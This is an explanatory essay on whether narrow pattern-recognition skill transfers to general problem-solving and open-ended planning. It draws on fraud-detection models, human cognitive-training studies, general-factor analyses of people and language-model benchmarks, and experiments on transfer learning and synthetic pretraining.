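# Whether narrow pattern recognition transfers to general problem-solving and open-ended planning

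## What pattern recognition, transfer and planning mean

Machine learning has produced many narrow systems, which are excellent at one family of tasks and useless at almost everything else. Card-fraud detectors are an example. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each card payment a risk score for the payments company Ant International. The score is based on the recent histories of the user, the card and the device, the details of the transaction, and a summary of the user's links to other users. In an eight-week trial on live traffic, the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores contained 29.79% of all payments later confirmed as bad, compared with 7.39% for the company's older system.

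This detector would need different inputs and labels to spot insurance fraud. An insurance claim has no card to follow from shop to shop. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes each claim from the Norwegian insurer Fremtind with 66 features, such as products held, past claims, premiums paid and household income. Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without any investigation and treats them as legitimate, so any fraud among them is mislabelled in the data.

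Designing a company's fraud strategy is yet another kind of job. At Ant International, separate software accepts or stops each payment based on the model's score, the rules in force and a budget for interventions. The strategy's designer, not the model, has to write those rules, set the budget at 0.5% of payments, and choose financial loss as the thing to reduce.

### Recognising a pattern and making a plan

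Pattern recognition here means using data to learn either a mapping from an input x to an output y or a probability distribution such as P(y|x), the chance of each output given the input. *Transfer Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Siblini, Coter and colleagues, 2021) describes the payment processor Worldline's detector in these terms, where x is about 20 facts about a payment (amount, country, merchant and so on) and y is fraud or no fraud. Roughly one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. P(y|x) does not include any action, so even a perfect estimate of it would give only the chance that a payment is fraudulent, not what would happen if the company blocked it.

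Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. The usual formal definition has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a starting state s₀ and a set of goal states G. T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. If the outcome is uncertain, a probability distribution P(s′|s, a) replaces T. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from s₀ to a state in G. A puzzle like Rubik's cube fits this definition exactly.

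Planning can still be hard with all five ingredients. With 30 possible actions at each step, there are about 590 trillion ten-step plans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the 1990s showing that classical planning problems are intractable in the worst case. Practical planners work by exploiting the structure of particular problems.

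In open-ended planning, some of the ingredients are missing and the planner has to find them. The fraud strategy is an example. Its goal is unsettled because reducing losses, insulting fewer customers and complying with the law conflict. Nobody has a complete list of actions, which could include blocking payments, asking for documents, rewording contracts or hiring investigators. The transitions depend on people who react. Han and colleagues trace one fraudster who changed cards after a rejection, changed both card and device after a second, and got through on the third attempt, two minutes after the first. A transition model fitted to behaviour under last year's rules may be wrong under this year's.

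Goldar and colleagues also had to decide how to measure success. Earlier work on money laundering mostly trained models to predict which customers a bank would report to the authorities. But a British review that the researchers cite found that institutions file many reports mainly to show that they comply, so a model could predict those reports perfectly without stopping any crime. The researchers therefore changed the target to cases where the insurer had also refused the claim, and invented a score that counts how many such cases turn up in the few percent of claims that staff have time to review. Choosing the target and the score was open-ended work, which the researchers did before giving the model any data.

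A plan can also distort the data it relies on. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines how insurers choose which claims to investigate. An insurer observes fraud only in the claims it investigates, so if it always picks those its model ranks highest, it never finds out what fraud it is missing among the rest. In the paper's simulations, this could leave the model permanently wrong about what fraud looks like. Choosing claims at random, with likelier frauds chosen more often, appeared to fix the problem. The insurer then has to use some investigations on claims that look innocent, a trade-off that remains even with a better classifier.

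### Near and far transfer

Transfer is the change in performance on one task (the target) caused by training on another (the source). It is near when the tasks are similar and far when they share little content. In a human example from the review *Cognitive Training*, studying algebra to get better at geometry would be near transfer, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese would be far transfer.

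The line between near and far transfer is vague, and distance has more than one dimension. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, set out nine dimensions and argued that a single effect size for "far transfer" makes no sense. *A Special Issue Introduction*, on cognitive psychology in education, lists six that concern context: the domain of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality. Worldline moved a fraud detector from online payments to payments at physical terminals, which changes the setting and little else. Moving to insurance claims would also change the domain, and moving to planning a strategy against fraud would change the purpose.

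*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways a source and a target can differ: in the inputs available, in the possible outputs, in how common each input is, P(x), and in how outputs depend on inputs, P(y|x). Worldline's source and target had nearly the same inputs and exactly the same possible outputs, so they differed mainly in the last two ways. Insurance fraud also differs in the inputs available, and a strategy has no agreed set of possible outputs.

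Where inputs and outputs do match, a theorem the survey quotes limits how badly things can go:

error on target ≤ error on source + ½ · d + λ

Here d measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are, and λ is a constant that depends on the problem and is small when some single classifier could do well on both. If d or λ is large, the ceiling is so high that an excellent source score doesn't guarantee a good target score. This can happen within what looks like one domain. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reports that four designs of attack detector for industrial networks all fitted their training network equally well, but detection collapsed on traffic from a different network. Test cases that differ from the training data in a stated way, as these did, are called out-of-distribution, while in-distribution test cases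 come from the same source as the training data.

### Measuring transfer

The basic measurement is a subtraction:

transfer = target score after source training − target score of the same model without source training

In a made-up example, an insurer has a small set of labelled claims for training and a separate test set containing 100 frauds. It trains the same model three times, changing only the data the model is trained on before the claims.

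| Training before the insurer's own claims | Frauds caught, of 100 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | (baseline) |
| Card payments | 52 | +12 |
| Claims from another country | 31 | −9 |

The last row shows negative transfer. Perhaps late reporting was a strong sign of fraud in the other country but means nothing in this one, and the insurer had too few labels to correct what the model had learned. The source that looks more similar made performance worse here, so similarity can't replace the subtraction as a measure of transfer.

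The baseline has to be "the same model". *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018), which formally defined negative transfer, explains that if the baseline were the best available algorithm, a weak algorithm that ignored the source data would count as a case of negative transfer, even though nothing had transferred. Comparing a large new model with a small old one has the same flaw.

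Han and colleagues trained a fraud model for a group of merchants in travel, entertainment and other trades, using 10% of the available labels. Recall, the share of bad payments that the model ranked among the riskiest 0.5%, was 4.67% from scratch and 8.67% when the model was first trained on payment histories from a different business, an online marketplace. This transfer gain of 4.00 points was larger than the gain from first training on the merchants' own histories, probably because the marketplace histories were longer, with about 30 events each compared with 8. With 25% of the labels, the gain from the marketplace shrank to 1.90 points. When the team used all the labels but a rival method for the first stage, recall fell from 8.11% to 6.10%. Runs varied by about a point either way, so this drop only suggests negative transfer. All these results show near transfer, since both the first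 stage and the final task used card payments.

A high target score with no baseline doesn't show transfer, especially when the target was in the training data. If a chatbot picks out 95 of 100 fraudulent claims in a published test, but the claims and their answers were on web pages it trained on, a lookup table could have done as well. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can get a system to any level of skill at a task, and the score then doesn't show how well the system generalises. People find this unintuitive because skill in a person does imply a wider ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have that ability, but a chess program can play well without it.

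### Where a model's skill comes from

Interpreting the experiments requires knowing what each stage of training did. Pretraining is the first, broad stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, while Ant International's model learns to match the first part of a payment history to a summary of what came after, without fraud labels. Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, such as the fraud labels staff have given to payments.

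In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts, an automatic check identifies the correct ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics with known answers and code that must pass tests, but poorly for fraud strategy, because no program can check a strategy. Many language models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as working memory.

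A narrow skill counts as generalising only if training on one family of tasks raises the score on another. A general method is easy to mistake for this kind of transfer. Ant International's older fraud system and the models Goldar and colleagues built for Fremtind both use boosted decision trees, a technique that works on almost any table of data, but nothing one system learned about cards was passed to the other. A broadly trained model can also be mistaken for a narrow skill that generalises. PRAGMA, a model from the bank Revolut, was trained on 24 billion banking events before its developers adapted it to credit scoring, fraud detection and other jobs, according to *CADENCE* (2026). Its breadth may come from the breadth of its data.

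### Is narrow skill a step towards general ability?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls it a fallacy to put narrow and general intelligence on one continuum. Journalists and companies hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. According to Mitchell, what narrow systems lack is common sense, meaning broad knowledge of the world and the ability to use it in new situations. Mitchell adds that networks often learn shortcuts, which are associations that give right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons.

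The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly endless data and tasks with little, but he thinks GPT-3 is a poor example of the fallacy because few-shot learning looks like a real step. Few-shot learning is a form of in-context learning in which the model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Ngo seems right about GPT-3. Dreyfus's argument shows that progress on a task need not be progress towards generality, but it doesn't rule out that some of it is. GPT-3 could attempt tasks nobody had specifically trained it for, whereas Deep Blue's skill at chess didn't carry over to other tasks.

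Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, rather than as skill itself, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how hard the generalisation was. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation: local (new cases of a known task), broad (unforeseen situations within a wide category of tasks) and extreme (new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones). The ARC-AGI puzzle tests apply this definition of intelligence, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that they may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

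Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a companion page to their book on AI risk, treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind the Go program AlphaGo were more general because they also mastered chess and Atari games, though they were still far from being able to fetch milk. This generality was in the methods, since training a network on Go did not teach it chess. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two newcomers to a town, one who memorises the route to each shop and another who studies a map, plans more slowly, and can drive anywhere. They concede that no mature formal theory of generality exists.

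Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general". They argue that humans are specialists, superb at what evolution selected for and good at chess only compared with other humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three. They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to beat humans at anything humans do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, but they don't define "useful". Measuring speed alone also ignores prior training, which Chollet's definition takes into account. A model already trained on a million insurance claims would adapt to another insurer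 very quickly because of that training, so its speed would be weak evidence of intelligence.

The disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about facts. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a forum essay that its author calls exploratory, separates two hypotheses. If general intelligence is compact, a few algorithms work for most real problems, and getting better at prediction in one domain should reliably help in others. If it is an ensemble of narrow skills, each new domain needs its own learning. Evidence from the human brain supports both hypotheses. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, which suggests separate parts. Yet in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille.

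## Why correlated abilities are not evidence of transfer

The oldest evidence for a compact general intelligence comes from human test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. He proposed that a single factor, g, underlies performance on all of them. Later studies found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores.

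Psychologists have tested for more than a century whether getting better at one mental task makes a person better at the rest, and have mostly found little benefit. Scores on different tests correlate in people, and even more strongly in AI, which makes it easy to assume mistakenly that improving at one task improves the others.

### What the general factor measures

The simplest model of the general factor is:

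score of person i on test j = λⱼ · gᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the person's level on the general factor, λⱼ is how heavily test j depends on it, and uᵢⱼ is everything specific to that person on that test, including practice. If scores and g have a standard deviation of 1 and the u terms are uncorrelated with each other and with g, the correlation between tests j and k is λⱼ · λₖ. Two tests that each have λ = 0.8 therefore correlate at 0.64.

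Practice on test j could raise g, which would raise every score, or it could raise only uᵢⱼ, which would raise only the score on test j. The correlation before training is 0.64 in both cases, so it doesn't show which will happen.

Extracting the factor from the data adds no evidence of transfer, because the factor only summarizes the correlations. If K tests all correlate at r with each other, the first component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounts for (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K of the total variance. For ten tests that correlate at 0.4, that share is 46%, whatever causes the correlations.

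Psychologists disagree about that cause. Some think g is a real property of the brain, such as processing speed. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small, independent elements, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. According to a newer theory, mutualism, abilities help each other grow during childhood. If mutualism is right, training one ability should help others, but if Thomson was right, it should help only as far as the elements overlap.

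### Thorndike and Woodworth's common elements

Experiments on transfer slightly predate Spearman's paper. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had five people practise marking every word containing both e and s. Before and after, they tested the same people on finding words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A scattered among other capitals. The gains in speed and accuracy carried over only partly to these tasks.

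Another participant, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and by the end took 30% less time and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech, W. was only 3% faster than before, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Small gains in speed may not be transfer, because eight people who took three of the letter and spelling tests twice, with no training in between, were 5–14% faster the second time, though they missed more words.

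In the group of five, accuracy improved most on words with s and p or with e and r, when the pages looked like the training pages. Those tasks still involved looking for an s or an e. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks have elements in common, which could be a letter, a habit of eye movement or an idea. They also recognized that two abilities might be correlated because of inborn capacity, even if improving one did not improve the other.

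The experiments were crude, as Thorndike and Woodworth admitted, with few participants and pages of uneven difficulty. The theory is also hard to test, because without a list of the elements in advance, almost any transfer can be attributed to a shared element afterwards. It does make the rough prediction that near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

### Chess lessons and working-memory training

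Chess players do better than other people on tests related to intelligence. *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) pooled seven studies with 485 participants and found a gap of 0.49 standard deviations, or about 7 points on an IQ scale. Chess might make people cleverer, or clever people might be more likely to take up chess. To find out which, researchers have to teach chess to children who didn't choose it.

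In *Beyond the 64 Squares*, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed 24 studies of chess lessons, with 5,221 participants. The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations overall and 0.38 in mathematics. But nearly all the studies lacked an active control group, in which children spend the same time on another new and demanding activity. Without such a group, the benefit could come from the excitement of a new activity or from teachers' expectations.

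Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, added the missing group by comparing 25 hours of chess lessons with 25 hours of checkers lessons, as well as with ordinary school, among 233 Italian pupils. On a six-question mathematics test, mean scores adjusted for age and earlier scores were 1.64 for the chess group, 1.75 for the checkers group and 1.83 for the ordinary group. The differences were not significant. A second experiment, with Go in place of checkers, also found no benefit from chess, but it had only one class per group.

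A much larger English trial, which Sala and Gobet also describe, randomly assigned classes to a year with or without chess lessons. A year after the lessons ended, the 1,965 pupils who had taken them and the 1,900 who hadn't did equally well in mathematics, science and literacy. The trial had no active control group, but that matters less here because there was no gain to explain.

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, looks like a better candidate for far transfer than chess. Ni, Gathercole and colleagues (2023) note in *Asymmetric negative transfer effects of working memory training* that working memory correlates strongly with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), reading comprehension and mental arithmetic. In a typical training task, the n-back, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item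 n places earlier.

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises the gains over active control groups as about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very similar to the trained ones, about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and under 0.1 on reasoning, reading and arithmetic. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with bigger gains in working memory did not have bigger gains in far transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better working memory was improving other abilities.

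The measured gain from training varies with the choice of control group. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* cites Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, who reported average gains in nonverbal reasoning after n-back training of 0.26 against untreated groups and 0.15 against treated ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues reported 0.44 and 0.06, respectively.

Gobet and Sala's review *Cognitive Training* combines 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. The table gives some of its estimates of far transfer in standard deviations. The first set includes every kind of control group. The second includes only active control groups and is corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results).

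| Training | All control groups | Active groups only, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The overall average fell from 0.12 to 0.00. The corrected chess figure is based on only three samples, but the estimates for the other kinds of training agree with it. The same checks did not eliminate the near-transfer effect.

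### Studies that still find far transfer

Some researchers dispute the importance of active control groups. In a later analysis, Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive groups. *Cognitive Training* objects that the analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. The trial in *Working memory training in healthy young adults* supports Au's finding, since its control groups did about equally well, but its trained group showed no far transfer.

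Another reply is that most studies stop too soon. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, followed 572 first-graders in Mainz, Germany. They randomly assigned 15 classes to half an hour of working-memory training a day for 25 school days, while 16 classes had normal lessons. Right after the training, the trained children were better at working-memory tasks but not significantly better at geometry or Raven's matrices, a puzzle test of fluid intelligence. A year later, they were ahead by 0.38 standard deviations in geometry and 0.24 on Raven's. Three years after the training, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

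This result deserves to be taken seriously because the children didn't know they were in an experiment, and the trained classes gave up 25 lessons of mathematics or German. A short-lived burst of motivation also wouldn't easily explain a gain that appeared months later. Gobet and Sala would still want a control group that did an equally novel and demanding computer task, and one trial with 31 classes can't overturn hundreds of null results.

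The pattern of gains also fits common elements fairly well. Eight of the ten training tasks were visual and spatial, as are geometry and Raven's matrices, and arithmetic didn't improve. Judd and Klingberg (2021), in *Training spatial cognition enhances mathematical learning in a randomized study*, found something similar in 17,648 children aged six to eight. All of them did seven weeks of mathematics training, and how much mathematics they learned depended partly on which kind of spatial or reasoning exercise they were randomly assigned alongside it. Klingberg told PsyPost that the study had no untrained group, so it could only compare one kind of training with another.

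Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi (2022), in *Near transfer to an unrelated N-back task*, argue that far transfer goes through near transfer, meaning that n-back training improves reasoning to the extent that it first improves performance on an n-back task the person hasn't practised. If so, averaging over everyone would hide real gains among those who achieve near transfer. *Cognitive Training* rejects a related argument, that people who gain more on the training task also gain more on reasoning. Both scores can rise together because a person had a good day at the second test. And if training helped some people and harmed nobody, the average gain should be above zero.

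Both sides accept the correlations, so they argue from experiments. *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Rode, Robson and colleagues, 2014) found strong correlations but almost no transfer in the same children. The researchers gave 156 third-graders an average of 17 training sessions, while 126 others had normal lessons. Children who did well on the training task tended to do well on other memory tests and in school achievement. The training greatly improved scores on the task itself, but its effects on the other tests were very small and inconsistent. In terms of the equation above, practice raised u but did not change g.

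### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as a mental test. The first factor is usually larger in models than in people. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, call the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

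| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Some of the 96 "models" in the last row are the same model at different effort settings. Zhu took the scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. These four did not form a factor of their own, and models that did well on exam questions generally did well on them too. A correlation between scores can't show that skill at exams carries over to practical work, whether the scores come from models or children.

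How much remains after the first factor depends partly on the method. One earlier analysis of 29 models found three factors. Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models, using a looser rule for how many to keep, while Zhu used a stricter rule and kept one. But when Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other 11, three factors did slightly better than one with the best-fitting statistical methods, while one did better with other methods.

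The first factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. But the groups had only eight and four models, far too few to establish a trend.

### How a general factor can arise without transfer

Suppose a company sells a yearly package of three separate programs, for chess, translation and fraud detection. The 2024 package scores 20, 30 and 25 on tests of the three skills, the 2025 package scores 50, 55 and 60, and the 2026 package scores 80, 85 and 90. Every pair of skills correlates above 0.99 across the packages, and a factor analysis would find one large general factor. But there is no transfer between the skills, because the programs share nothing. The scores rose together because the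 company spent more on all three programs each year.

A language model is a single network, but its training can have a similar effect. A larger training set usually contains more chess games, more contracts and more computer code, so the model gets more practice at each skill separately. A larger network can also store more of what it learns about each. As Krakauer points out, developers also train on overlapping data from the internet, design each model to beat the last, and optimise for well-known benchmarks. Performance on many different tasks therefore improves together from early models to later ones.

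In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark cut the factor's share of common variance (the variance that benchmarks share) from 74.5% to about 60%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for scale on an older leaderboard, and according to Zhu the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

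Much of the correlation remains after both adjustments. Transfer could account for some of it, but so could differences in data, budget and engineering skill between developers whose models came out in the same month. The factor analyses still help buyers choose a model, since someone who knows a model's scores on 11 benchmarks can make a good guess at the twelfth. But a developer can't use them to determine whether training the model on one of those benchmarks would improve its scores on the others.

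A controlled experiment can test for transfer by training one copy of a model on the source task and another for just as long on unrelated material in a similar format, then comparing them on the target task. The second copy is a control, like the checkers class, because both copies get any benefit that comes from practice at writing answers in the right format. Researchers have run experiments of this general kind by training language models on chess and other games.

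Skills could transfer differently in machines than in people. The working-memory programs that Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed gave people roughly ten hours of practice on top of years of schooling, whereas a developer can train a model on millions of examples and change any of its weights. The human experiments are a reason to distrust the correlations, but they can't show how far a skill transfers in a machine.

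## How prediction training produces reusable features and learning from examples

Researchers can copy part of what one neural network has learned into a fresh network and measure how much it helps. Such experiments, and others like them, point to two ways in which learning to predict one sort of data can help with another. The network may have developed features, internal detectors for things such as edges in a photograph, that are also useful for the new task. Or it may have become capable of in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in its input.

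### What early and late layers carry over

A deep network processes its input in layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested which layers are reusable. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the network trained on A into a new network, kept them fixed, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained wholly on B, the copied layers were general, at least for B.

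The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. They respond to edges and patches of colour, which nearly every network trained on photographs learns to detect. The third layer transferred slightly less well, and layers four to seven transferred worse still. Specialisation to the old task was only part of the reason. As a control, the team copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B's own task, and accuracy still fell when the copied layers ended in the middle of the network. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the retrained layers could not recover. Specialisation was the main problem only in layers six and seven.

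Features also transferred less well when the two halves were less alike. When one half held man-made objects and the other natural things, freezing all the copied layers lowered accuracy by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Even these features worked better than random ones, which left the network close to guessing once three or more layers were random. When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning on B, the network ended up 1.6% better on average than one trained only on B, even though B had about 645,000 images. A control network that trained just as long without seeing A did not show this gain.

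All of this is near transfer, from photographs to photographs, but it suggests that, roughly, early layers carry over to many tasks and late layers only to similar ones.

### A scaling law for transfer

How much is the reuse worth? Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured it in units of data. They pretrained language models on English text, trained them further on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. The "effective data transferred", D_T, is the extra Python that a Python-only model would have needed to reach the same loss (its average prediction error). A simple formula fitted the results:

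D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in the further training. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. The other three numbers come from fitting the curve, where k sets the overall size of the effect, α sets how fast it grows with the amount of Python, and β sets how fast it grows with model size. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

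For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, so pretraining on English was equivalent to about 475 times the Python the model had. The measured curve puts the multiplier nearer 1,000, so the fit is rough here. A model ten times larger would have a D_T 2.4 times as large, about the same increase as from 100 times more Python. Because α is less than 1, the multiplier shrinks as Python is added, falling by a factor of about 6.6 for ten times more Python.

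Text from the internet contains some Python, which could have produced the effect without any transfer from English. Before any further training, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues then mixed in that much more Python. If stray Python had been the explanation, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original benefit came from English.

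The team tested the law on only one target, Python, and each new pair of source and target needs new experiments to find k, α and β. The law can therefore predict how a source's help grows once somebody has measured it, but not whether a new source will help. It describes loss, not success at any task. It holds only when target data is scarce, meaning less than a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1% of its best performance. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch, a case of negative transfer that the researchers call ossification.

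The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses one that does:

loss = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data (plus one), f is the amount of target data, and the other letters are fitted constants. As p grows, the term with A disappears but G stays. G therefore measures the part of the target that a model cannot learn from any amount of pretraining data.

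### Pretraining on patterns without meaning

Python programs contain English comments and function names, so Python and English share obvious elements. A harder test of far transfer starts from data with no human content.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the behaviour of elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps, with each cell's next colour depending only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The eight possible neighbourhoods give 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules produce stripes, some apparent noise, and a few intricate structures in between. The researchers trained a separate copy on each rule they chose. They then froze everything except the input and output layers, and trained those on puzzles inspired by the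 ARC tests, on the next moves in strong players' chess games, and on the counting game Nim.

Models trained on more complex rules tended to do better, with correlations between complexity and performance of 0.73 on easy puzzles, 0.39 on hard ones, 0.44 on chess and 0.63 on Nim. Some of the most chaotic rules gave poor results on the hard puzzles and chess. Shuffling the automaton's steps removed much of the benefit on easy puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity".

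The experiment shows that training on some kinds of meaningless data leaves a network with more reusable features than training on others, but the results don't support the stronger claim. Nearly all the models eventually reached near-perfect accuracy on the puzzles, so the scores measure how fast they learned. A correlation of 0.39 means that complexity accounts for about 15% of the variation in that speed. On Nim, most models never got above 20% accuracy. The chess task was to guess a human player's next move, which is recognition rather than planning.

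Later studies tested whether a short warm-up on such data improves a real language model. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated grids of cells using a small random network as the update rule, with a new rule for every sequence. Before ordinary pretraining, they trained models on 164 million tokens (the units a model reads, here small patches of the grid) of this data. The warm-up lowered a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity on web text from 14.66 to 13.82. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary web text gave no improvement, with a perplexity of 14.69.

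The gains in reasoning were smaller and less consistent. On school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. Performance on one of two coding tests did not improve significantly.

Even the drop in perplexity depended on the baseline. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. They then changed the spread of the random numbers used to initialize the model's word representations. That change alone improved the model without the warm-up by 9.0%, and the automata no longer added anything. Lee and colleagues had tested simpler ways of setting the initial weights and found that none could replace the automata,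 but they had not tested this one.

Stern and colleagues did find that with only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, training first on automata or nested brackets helped even the best-tuned models. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When both approaches used the same total computation, moving part of it to synthetic data never lowered the error on language. Training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text worked better.

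Other teams report more positive results. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that after a warm-up that made up 0.1–0.3% of the data, models reached the same loss with 55% of the usual English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, a warm-up on interleaved brackets raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, compared with 0.2 points for the same warm-up on ordinary text. The gain remained after 100 billion tokens of pretraining, but the team did not vary the starting weights and ran most configurations only once.

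Yamaguchi and colleagues found that warming up on brackets improved a model's ability to retrieve something from much earlier in a text. It didn't consistently improve grammar, even though brackets have a nested structure like that of sentences. The warm-ups that helped all required the model to find a particular earlier position, such as the opening bracket that matches a closing one. Removing duplicates from a list doesn't require this, and it lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. Bracket matching and removing duplicates are both simple, abstract exercises, and a developer couldn't tell by looking at them which would help and which would do harm.

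In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) identified a mechanism, the induction circuit, that could be behind much of this. It is a pair of operations inside a language model that finds the last place the current token appeared and predicts whatever followed it. If "Mrs Okafor" came up earlier, the circuit predicts "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". The team warmed models up on natural language and then reset their vocabulary, so knowledge of particular words could not carry over. Transplanting just this circuit into a random network gave about 80% of the warm-up's benefit after 30 million words of further training. A hand-built circuit with no information about language gave the full benefit.

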